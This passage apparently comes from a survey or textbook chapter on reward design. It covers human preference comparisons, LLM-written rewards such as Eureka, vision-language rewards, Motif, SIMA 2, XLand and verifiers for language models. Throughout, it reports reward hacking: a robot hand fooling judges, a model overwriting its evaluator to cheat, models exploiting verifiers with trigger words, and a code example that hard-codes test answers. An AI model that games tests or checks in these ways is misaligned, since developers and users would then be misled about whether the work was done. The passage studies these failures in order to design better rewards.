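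Human answers worked clearly worse than the program's in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the person cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points, so the agent could gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. People tried to guide the agent even though the instructions told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In addition, 5 to 10 percent of the human answers were wrong, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

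Comparisons also give little information about how much better one outcome is than another. A judge who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the reward model the same label as one who prefers 100 points to 10. The model can learn the difference only indirectly, for example from other pairs in which the judge prefers 100 points to 11.

### Exploiting the reward model or the judge

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. These agents never did significantly better than agents trained while people or the program kept correcting the reward model, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly.

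Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Clips from an untrained agent rarely show how to win a point, so the reward model had learned only part of the reward.

As training moves the agent's behaviour away from what people judged, the reward model's predictions become less reliable, but new comparisons correct them. When Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting judgments during training, they saw temporary drops in performance but no lasting exploitation of the reward model. Designers should therefore plan to collect judgments throughout training, especially since later work has found that the true reward can fall as an agent optimizes a learned reward harder.

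New judgments can't correct a mistake that the judges keep making. In another OpenAI experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had a firm grip. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the single camera angle, from which people could not tell whether the hand was holding the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

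The hand is a counterexample to the assumption that judging is easier than doing. Anyone in the same room could have seen that the hand was holding nothing, but the clips didn't show this. Before collecting thousands of comparisons, a designer can check whether people can tell success from a good imitation of it from the clips alone. If they can't, a second camera or a touch sensor may help more than additional comparisons.

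### Confusing means with ends

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to introduce a problem with learning rewards from choices. People often prefer a situation because of what it leads to, but the standard method assumes they choose by the rewards within the clip, so it may assign a high reward to the situation itself.

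They show how badly this can go in an environment with three states, called the start, the means and the end. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the start reaches the means with probability ε. From the means, it can stay or move to the end, and from the end it returns to the start. The true reward is 0 at the start, −1 at the means and M at the end. With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always tries to move spends an average of 15 steps at the start and one step in each other state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average.

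Suppose people judge each state by its *value*, the reward they expect from that point on, relative to this average. If the start has a value of 0, the end has a value of 20 − 1.12 = 18.9, because the agent receives 20 there and then returns to the start. The means has a value of −1 − 1.12 + 18.9 = 16.8, because the agent loses 1 there but then goes straight to the end.

| State | True reward | Value, and so learned reward |
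|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.8 |
| End | 20 | 18.9 |

Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same state in this way, and give enough answers to connect all the states, the standard method learns the values as if they were rewards. Under the learned reward, going round the three states earns (16.8 + 18.9)/17 = 2.1 per step, while staying at the means earns 16.8. So the agent stays at the means forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst of any policy here.

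Even partly confusing reward with value can keep the agent at the means. With these numbers, a learned reward that is 87 percent true reward and 13 percent value is enough. The standard method learns some mixture of the two from longer clips, so longer clips may reduce the problem without removing it. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture keeps the agent at the means when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

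The values would have been harmless as potentials. An agent would gain 16.8 for moving from the start to the means, gain 2.1 for going on to the end, and lose 18.9 for returning to the start. Staying at the means would add nothing. The harm comes from rewarding the agent with the value again at every step, as the practice race does with its returning targets. A designer who suspects that people are judging progress could therefore try using the learned model as a potential, but would still need a separate reward for reaching the goal.

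Marklund and colleagues expect problems when the best states are hard to revisit, but a state on the way to them is easy to revisit and has no reward of its own. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A patient who resists washing their hands for a minute has taken a step towards recovery, so professionals would prefer sessions where this happens. But a cured patient needs no more sessions. An AI therapist trained on those preferences might keep prompting the same one-minute success and never ask for anything harder.

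They cite a real case from Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key it needed. This matches the three-state example, since the agent could reach the top rung repeatedly but finish the level only once. However, the frozen reward models that Ibarz and colleagues tested appear to have learned from the program's answers, which depended only on points scored within the clips. Ibarz and colleagues instead blame imprecise timing, because a model that learns from totals over whole clips may assign reward to the moments just before a point. The case therefore shows what happens when a model rewards a step toward the goal, but it is weak evidence that people's foresight was the cause.

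The human answers in the same study are clearer evidence about people. The annotator preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Telling people to ignore the future was evidently not enough. An alternative is to change the formula to account for the value of the final state in each clip, but Marklund and colleagues think separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult.

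### Minecraft tasks judged by people

Researchers can hide an Atari game's score from the agent and use it afterwards to check the result. The Minecraft tasks in the MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 had no score: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen, and building a house that suits its village. Entrants received human demonstrations, and judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done the task better.

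The organizers wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, but the winning teams in both years combined learned components with hand-written code for parts of the tasks. In 2022, entrants could also start from VPT, the model that had learned to play from videos. Even the best entries performed well below human players. As in NetHack, where hand-written programs also did well, having a good way to judge the result didn't make the task easy to learn.

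Language models have since made building much easier. On MC-Bench, a website that appeared in 2025, they write code that builds what a prompt describes, and visitors vote between pairs of finished builds. The models don't have to find their way around a village or place blocks with a mouse and keyboard, so success there doesn't mean a model could have won BASALT.

Comparisons have had a larger effect on language models. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using demonstrations and a reward model fitted to human rankings. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Like building a house, answering a request helpfully has no built-in score. But a model that has learned from internet text can already produce plausible answers, so people have something useful to compare from the start. The Atari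 agents in Montezuma's Revenge needed demonstrations before their behavior was useful to compare.

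## Having language and vision models write or supply the reward

When an agent learns from human judgments, people have to keep supplying them throughout training. A model already trained on internet text or images can take over much of this work. It can write the reward function as a program, which people can read and edit, or it can score the agent's behaviour directly, without a readable rule behind the scores.

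### How Eureka writes reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used the language model GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. Their program, also called Eureka, first gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward. A script keeps only the parts of the code that define the state and the actions, which show what quantities a reward could use. The prompt adds only general advice, such as returning each term of the reward separately.

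GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate rewards independently. Some contain bugs and don't run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trains an agent with each working candidate and measures how well the agent does the task, using a separate *fitness function*, F. It sends the candidate with the highest F back to GPT-4, along with a record of how F and each term of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 uses this record to write 16 new versions. For example, a term that stayed flat throughout training may need a different scale. When the researchers sent back only F, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

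Each search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 rewards.

One of the published examples is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. After revision, the reward is

0.5 × exp(−30 × rotation error) + 0.3 × exp(−10 × distance) − 0.2 × spin penalty,

where the distance is from the object to the nearest fingertip. GPT-4 had raised the 30 from 20, changed the form of the distance term and added the spin penalty. This penalty is 0 up to an angular speed of 0.5 and exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above it, so it shrinks as the object spins faster. The hand loses 0.12 per step at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at 1.5, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. Anyone who reads the code can notice this, but the search can't, because it selects rewards only by F.

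The researchers tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, including 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by the experts who designed the tasks on 83 percent of tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 percent. That is 24 of the 29 tasks, but the detailed results show that Eureka only matched the experts on some of those 24. The training settings favoured the experts, because the benchmarks' designers had tuned them to suit the original rewards. But Eureka chose its rewards using the same F that was used for the comparison, and it had hundreds of attempts to raise it.

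Eureka did even better when it started from an expert's reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at building a reward from them. This fits the Hungry-Thirsty study, where most people added terms to a reward that already worked.

### The measure of success has to exist already

Eureka needs F to decide which candidate to keep. In these experiments, F came with the benchmark. For the two-handed tasks, F measured only whether the robot had succeeded.

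F can be much cruder than a training reward, because it only has to rank agents that have finished training. A measure too sparse to learn from may still be good enough to choose between rewards. Eureka therefore automates reward shaping but still needs a person to define success.

A wrong F would steer the search toward the wrong behavior. Suppose the designers of the practice race used the game's score as F. A candidate reward that taught the boat to circle the bay would get 600, and one that taught it to race straight would get 130, so Eureka would keep the first and ask GPT-4 for more like it. If F were instead the number of steps left when the boat finishes, racing straight would get 100 and the other two plans would get 0.

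For tasks with no such measure, Ma and colleagues propose that a person watch the trained agent and write the feedback. They tried this with a simulated humanoid learning to run. This agent ran a little slower than the one Eureka had trained using F, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it in video comparisons. Its gait was safer and more stable, as the person had asked. So even when F is available, it can leave out something people care about.

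In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had a language model write the measures too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and its goal. The language model writes three evaluation programs, each with its own measure, and the system combines their votes to pick the best candidate reward function. The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using a small, cheap language model. LEARN-Opt's best run was comparable to Eureka's or better, but on every task, the average run of either system did worse than the environment's default reward.

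A designer would therefore need several runs and a way to pick the best one. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best runs with measures they had written themselves, which a designer without a measure couldn't do. Their goals, such as making a robot "run forward as fast as possible", were also easy to turn into numbers. The experiment doesn't show whether a language model could write a sound measure for sportsmanship in a race.

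### Later reward-writing systems

Most of Eureka's successors change how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) organizes the search as a tree, using methods like those game programs use to look ahead. *EvoNav* (2026) writes rewards for robot navigation in three stages. In the first stage, it gives the language model every candidate's score instead of only the best candidate's.

Eureka bases each round on the best reward from the round before, so one bad round can set the search back. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the five best rewards found so far. It prompts the language model to try something new, make a good reward more stable, or combine two good ones, and gradually shifts from new ideas to refinements.

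Chang and colleagues compared the systems on six tasks using the same language model. A score of 0 means the agent performed no better than with a sparse reward, and 1 means it performed as well as with the experts' reward. The last column shows the average without the task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

| Reward | Average, six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
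| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The experts' reward opened the cabinet only 12 percent of the time, so R²E's perfect success rate on that task gives it a score of 8.1, which is more than half of its total. Without that task, the systems rank in the same order, but the differences are much smaller. R²E still selects rewards using the benchmark's own measure, so it doesn't help with tasks that lack one.

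Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, have the language model design a motion as well as a reward. In their system, RoboForge, GPT-6 Astra first designs a *reference motion*, a sequence of poses for the robot to imitate, and then a reward for following it. After the robot trains, GPT-6 Astra examines its attempts and revises the motion, the reward or both. When a gorilla-shaped robot had to do a handstand, for example, the final motion had it fold its legs inward before turning upside down, which kept it balanced.

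In a study, 57 people rated RoboForge's results 3.97 on average, compared with 2.10 for a system that revised only the reward, as Eureka does. The reward-only system tried just two rounds of two candidates, so its score is weak evidence of how a full Eureka search would perform. A version of RoboForge that never revised its first motion scored 3.60, so most of the improvement came from having a motion to imitate, and revision added less. For a task like a handstand, describing the movement may be easier than finding reward terms that produce it.

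### Scoring an image against a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used a model to score behaviour directly. Their model, CLIP, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and another that does the same for a sentence. Its training on captioned images makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the caption fits the image. The designer writes a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the reward at each step is

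R = (g · s) / (|g| |s|),

where g is the vector for the sentence and s is the vector for the current image. This is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, with g = (1, 0), an image at (0.8, 0.6) earns 0.8 and one at (0.6, 0.8) earns 0.6.

Much of an image has nothing to do with the task. The designer can therefore add a neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", and give more weight to differences along the line from the neutral vector to the goal vector. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

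R = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²,

where p is the point on that line closest to s. At α = 0 this is the same as the cosine, and at α = 1 only the position along the line counts. In the kneeling task, intermediate values brought the reward closer to human labels.

The main experiment used the plain cosine to teach a simulated humanoid eight poses, with one sentence for each. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

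| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, because the images look so similar. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot, which has round feet.

The robot's success depended on how the simulation looked. With the original colours and camera, it learned to kneel in 36 percent of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91 percent, and a better camera position to 100 percent. Model size had an even larger effect. The robot never learned to kneel with the three smaller versions of CLIP, but did so every time with the largest. But the match between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with size, so a designer couldn't have used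 it to predict which model would be good enough.

Because this reward depends on a single image, it suits poses better than movements. A short sentence may also leave out part of what the designer wants, and a better model can't fix that. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore advise monitoring the trained agent independently.

In 2022, Linxi Fan and colleagues applied the same idea to Minecraft with MineCLIP, a CLIP model they trained on data from the game and used to reward agents for tasks described in words. This avoids relying on a model trained mostly on photographs, but Rocamonde and colleagues point out that it requires a lot of labelled data from one game.

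### Motif and the hallucinated oracle

NetHack prints short messages about events, such as "The door opens." In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of these messages to the language model Llama 2 and asked which was the better sign of progress. They then fitted a reward model to its answers, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with human choices. Llama 2 did not have to play the game or receive the agent's actions as input.

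To discourage repetition, the researchers divided the reward for each message by a power of the number of times it had appeared in that game. Suppose the practice race used a similar rule, with the nth hit on a target worth 10/n points. Twenty laps would then earn 108 points instead of 600, less than the 130 for racing straight. But doing ten laps and then completing the course would earn 218, so the boat would still waste time in the bay before finishing.

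An agent trained only on a reward derived from Llama 2's preferences achieved a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. The agent trained only on the score hurried down into the dungeon, where stronger monsters killed it. The one trained only on Llama 2's preferences fought more monsters and lived longer. The designers could also steer the agent by changing Llama 2's prompt. For example, asking Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximize their gold more than doubled the gold collected.

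Klissarov and colleagues think the reward works partly because it favors actions that tend to lead to progress. Opening a door is worth little in itself but often leads somewhere new. Rewarding it treats a means as an end, a confusion Marklund and colleagues warn about, although here it helped the agent. Dividing the reward by the message count probably limits the danger, because the agent gains less and less from opening doors repeatedly.

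The method went wrong in a task where the agent had to find a character called the oracle, who lives more than five levels down. The environment gave 50 points for reaching the oracle, and the researchers added Llama 2's reward to help. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. This agent succeeded in about 30 percent of games, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Other monsters then appear as random characters, and if the agent stayed near one without attacking, the monster sometimes appeared as the oracle. The environment checked only how nearby characters appeared, so it counted the task as complete.

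The fault lay in the environment's own check, since Llama 2 wasn't used to determine whether the agent had found the oracle. An agent trained on the environment's reward alone didn't discover the trick, probably because it couldn't survive long enough. With Llama 2's reward, the agent learned the skills it needed to reach the loophole. Dharna and colleagues cite the case as evidence that large pretrained models can make existing kinds of reward hacking worse. A designer who adds a helpful reward should therefore test the old one again, even if it has never caused trouble.

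A reworded prompt with almost the same meaning produced an agent that went down to look for the real oracle. That solved the problem in this experiment, but nobody could have predicted it from the two prompts. Klissarov and colleagues also tried counting success only when the agent wasn't hallucinating. The agent succeeded less often but still did well. This fix is more dependable because it closes the loophole under any prompt.

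### SIMA 2

SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing, then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with a *verifier*, a program that decides whether a task was done (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025).

Gemini supplied the reward only in a later stage called self-improvement, meant for games where nobody had written verifiers or recorded demonstrations for training. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable from the current position, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. The task-setting model can identify weak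 skills and propose more tasks to practice them.

The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of self-improvement, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players.

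The Gemini judge that supplied the reward also produced these scores, so some of the gains could come from the agent learning what the judge scores highly rather than getting better at the tasks. The team adjusted the judge's instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, but it doesn't report how often the judge was wrong, either before or after the agent trained on its scores. It could have measured those errors with programs like the ones it already had for other ASKA tasks, or with human ratings like the ones it used in several other games, where it used five per video because people disagreed about success.

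Better evidence comes from a test in which people told the agent what to do as it played the early stages of ASKA. The improved agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour, which requires progress in the game regardless of the judge's score. The team also trained the agent in city scenes created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. The agent improved on most tasks in natural scenes it had not trained on, though those results again rely on Gemini's scores.

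### Human work saved and errors added

These models save a lot of human work. Christiano and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of human comparisons for each task, while Rocamonde and colleagues needed one sentence. Llama 2 labelled the NetHack messages without human comparisons, and a Gemini judge can score a new task as soon as another model proposes it. Developers now use similar judges with written criteria to train language models.

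Even a small error rate in the judge can do a lot of harm when a task is new to the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts, and the judge recognizes every success but also passes 5 percent of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge passes 100 successes and 45 failures, so 31 percent of the attempts it rewards are failures. Once the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, failures make up less than 1 percent of rewarded attempts. But the agent may never reach that rate if the 45 failures share a behaviour, such as stopping next to an object without picking it up, because training will make that behaviour more frequent.

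Collecting new judgments throughout training, as Ibarz and colleagues did, helps only if most of the new judgments are correct. If Gemini mistakes standing beside a campfire for putting it out, it will probably make the same mistake in later videos.

Reward code has the advantage that its faults are visible and stay the same from one attempt to the next. A person can read the spin penalty in Eureka's example and correct it in a minute. A direct score covers tasks that nobody can write in code, but people can find its errors only by comparing it with something else. Designers who use a model as the judge should therefore use some of the time saved to have people rate a random sample of attempts throughout training, especially those with the highest scores.

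## Rewarding thousands of tasks at once

Sony's designers could watch Sophy drive and adjust eight reward terms by hand because they had one task. A developer who trains one agent on 50,000 tasks needs 50,000 rewards. Spending 15 minutes reading each reward would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The developer therefore has to write a procedure that generates the rewards, and can inspect only that procedure and a sample of its results.

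### Goals built from simple conditions

XLand, a set of three-dimensional game worlds from DeepMind, generates its tasks and their rewards together. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built every goal from conditions that the simulator can check exactly, such as whether a player is near, on, holding or able to see something. A goal joins conditions with "and", and may offer several such combinations as alternatives. For example:

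(hold a purple sphere AND be near a yellow sphere) OR (see the opponent AND the opponent is not holding a yellow sphere).

Each condition counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The value of a combination is the smallest value among its conditions, and the reward is the largest value among the combinations. If a player holds the purple sphere far from any yellow one, the first combination has a value of 0. If the player can also see an empty-handed opponent, the second has a value of 1, so the reward is 1. A game lasts 900 steps, and without discounting the return is the number of steps on which the goal holds.

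With about 200 conditions and three alternatives of three conditions each, this scheme allows more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games. Hide and seek needs only one condition per player. After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including versions of capture the flag it had never played.

A scheme this large also produces useless tasks. "See a purple sphere or don't see one" gives a reward at every step, whatever the agent does. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) therefore compared its agent, AdA, with a policy that does nothing, and used a task for training only if the two scores met certain conditions. Another version of the training favoured tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room to improve. AdA received no shaping rewards, yet it learned to solve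 unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

XLand's goals can't express "fetch the sphere without ever going near the pyramid", because the reward depends only on the current state. They also can't rank alternatives or represent a task as half done. Because the conditions describe physical relations, no combination of them means "play fairly".

AdA's version of XLand works around part of this by changing the world instead of the reward. Its tasks include rules, one of which replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close. An agent that has to hold a purple cube must then make one first, so the goal requires steps in a fixed order even though the reward doesn't specify them. These rules brought the number of possible tasks above 10⁴⁰. Researchers still use such tasks, and *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement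 Learning* (2026) trains agents on a simpler grid version.

Rewards are easier to specify in XLand than for real work. Nobody cares whether a purple sphere is near a yellow one, so any behaviour that makes that condition true counts as success. But people who ask for a computer program want it to work, which an automatic check can only approximate.

### Verifiers for language models

Language models now train on large collections of tasks in mathematics, programming and computer use. Each task comes with a verifier, which usually gives an attempt a reward of 1 or 0. There are a few types of verifier.

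| Verifier | How it produces the reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Software tests | Run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs | Errors on every other input |
| Script for computer use | Inspects the result, such as whether a file exists | Damage elsewhere on the computer |
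| Grader with written criteria | A language model decides which criteria a response meets | Anything the criteria leave out, and the grader's own mistakes |

A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected attempt gets −0.58, so training makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If one of the two accepted attempts is wrong, it gets the same 1.73 as the correct one. If the verifier accepts all eight or none of them, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that task.

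### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the verifier runs three tests. The list [3, 1, 4] should give 4, [7] should give 7, and [−2, −5] should give −2. This function passes all three:

```
def largest(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 4]:
        return 4
    if numbers == [7]:
        return 7
    return -2
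```

The function that stores the test answers gets the full reward of 1, but returns −2 for almost any other list. Another function tries to find the largest number by starting with 0 and replacing it whenever a larger number appears in the list. This works for every list that contains a positive number, but it returns 0 for [−2, −5] and fails the third test. If the reward requires passing every test, this function gets 0. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would raise that to 0.67, which is still less than the function with stored answers gets.

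Hiding the tests and drawing new inputs for every attempt would make the stored answers useless, but the model must also have no way to change the tests. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model could overwrite its own evaluator. The model ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the problems.

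A formal proof establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down, so it may be easier to cheat than it seems. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write *specifications*, precise statements of what an existing program does. A proof tool called Dafny then checks each specification against the program. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a model might write that the result is at least as big as every number in the list. Dafny can prove this, but the specification would also allow an answer of 100 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The specification "true" is weaker still, since it holds for any program.

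To reward more informative specifications, the researchers ran each program, replaced its outputs with wrong ones, and counted how many wrong outputs a specification ruled out. A candidate earns 0.05 if the response contains usable Dafny code, 0.15 more if it compiles, and 0.30 more if the proof succeeds. It also earns 0.50 times the fraction of wrong outputs it rules out. With four wrong outputs, ruling out one earns a total of 0.625, and ruling out three earns 0.875.

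The whole reward drops to 0 if the model changes the original program, adds an "assume" statement (which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof), or writes an empty specification such as "true". Without the rule against empty specifications, "true" would earn 0.50 for passing the first three stages, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed the proof would earn 0.20. Even after training, the largest model's specifications passed the proof in only 10.4 percent of attempts on the main benchmark, so a model could easily have learned to write empty ones instead.

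Both safeguards depend on the designers having thought of the trick. For a list of positive numbers, the specification "the result is positive" isn't empty, but it rules out few plausible wrong answers. If the filter missed this specification, it would earn a reward of at least 0.50, though the term for wrong outputs would still reward the model for improving on it. Huang and colleagues did not test the safeguards separately, but they removed the reward for a successful proof. The model's specifications then ruled out more wrong outputs, but they failed the proof more often than before reinforcement learning.

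### How often verifiers are wrong

Suppose 2 percent of the developer's 50,000 tasks, or 1,000 tasks, have a verifier that a model can exploit. Someone who checked 100 tasks at random would expect to find two of these, and would have a 13 percent chance of finding none. As with an unreliable judge, the errors matter most while honest success is rare. If the model solves 10 percent of the sound tasks and exploits all the faulty ones, 17 percent of its rewards come from cheating.

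Measured error rates are often well above 2 percent. Gupta and Joshi collect these among others:

| Verifier | What researchers measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for comparing mathematical answers | Correct answers rejected | 10.4% |
| The same rule | Wrong answers accepted | 0% |
| Language model judging the same benchmark | Correct answers rejected | 16.2% |
| The same language model | Wrong answers accepted | 33.6% |
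| Tests for software repairs | Sampled tasks where an attacker got a known wrong repair accepted | 28.5% |
| Scripts that grade tool use | Exploit rate across 13 leading models | 0% to 22.3% |

These rates don't all measure the same thing. The attacker in the fifth row was searching for a weakness, so 28.5 percent is the share of tasks that had one, not how often a model in training would find it.

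Some of the errors are trivial to fix. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct mathematical answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four common checkers. The best accepted 95.2 percent and the worst 53.8 percent. The worst two were configurations of the same library, and they disagreed about half the time. In one of them, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, so a correct answer could lose its reward because of a full stop.

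Another checker accepted numbers within 0.01 percent of the right answer, so it rejected answers that were off by one when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. That tolerance may be reasonable for a measurement, but not for a counting problem, such as how many ways guests can be seated. Xin trained no models, and real answers won't contain these variations as often as the test did, so the study doesn't show how much the errors affect learning.

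The effect on learning depends heavily on whether a model can cause the error. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong responses with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, entirely at random. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

At a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7. Correct responses still earn more than incorrect ones on average, so the model learns to give them, though from a weaker signal. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model still reached 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 percent under correct rewards. A different model collapsed when they reversed 30 percent, so J alone doesn't predict how well training will work.

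An error that a model can trigger is far more harmful than a random one. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct verifier. A language model used as a judge similarly accepted phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and after training against it, 94 percent of responses consisted only of "Thought Process:". A developer should therefore worry less about a checker that fails at random 10 percent of the time than about one that fails whenever a certain word appears.

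### Reward can rise while accuracy falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin work out when such errors take over. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects correct work, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 while q grows from 0.2 to 0.6. The average reward has risen by more than half, but correct responses have fallen from 40 to 32 percent. In general, correctness falls during training whenever

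p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

They identify two influences on q. First, wrong responses affect each training update in proportion to their share of the accepted ones, so they reinforce themselves more as they become more common. The second influence is what correct and wrong responses have in common. An update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour accepted wrong responses even more, or it may work against them.

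Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. Two cases can have the same verifier even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the prompts, responses and rewards follow the same pattern, and no program working only from them can tell the cases apart, however much of the training is logged. A person who reads the function with the stored answers can spot the fault, but only by knowing what the task was meant to achieve, which isn't recorded in the rewards.

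For a demonstration, they had a small language model replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers then checked whether some of the accepted responses were fully correct and used the results to make wrong ones less likely, without slowing the growth in acceptance. Correctness rose to 97.2 percent when they checked every accepted response and to 95.2 percent when they checked a quarter.

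That is encouraging for a developer who can check only some of the work. But the task had a single planted shortcut, and the model had already learned to use it before reinforcement learning began. Real tasks may contain many rare shortcuts, and a sample could miss them.

### Written criteria

No answer key exists for a request such as "What should I do about my chest pain?" Developers write a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and use a language model to check which ones a response meets. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for mentioning a heart attack, and 2 for listing risk factors. A response that does the first two earns 8 of 10 points, or 0.8. If it also recommends a useless remedy, it still earns 0.8, because no criterion covers that. A rubric can subtract points for mistakes, but someone has to think of each mistake in advance.

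Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the grader's mistakes from gaps in the criteria. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, then had three leading language models judge the results. Before training, 10.3 percent of the weak grader's verdicts on medical criteria gave credit where at least two of the three judges would not.

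During training, the researchers looked at criteria the model had just begun to get credit for. With the weak grader, all three judges rejected 39 percent of these new credits early in medical training and 65 percent by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. An error rate from before training is a different measure, but the results suggest that it can badly understate what a model will exploit. Typical grading mistakes included giving credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim that the response only implied.

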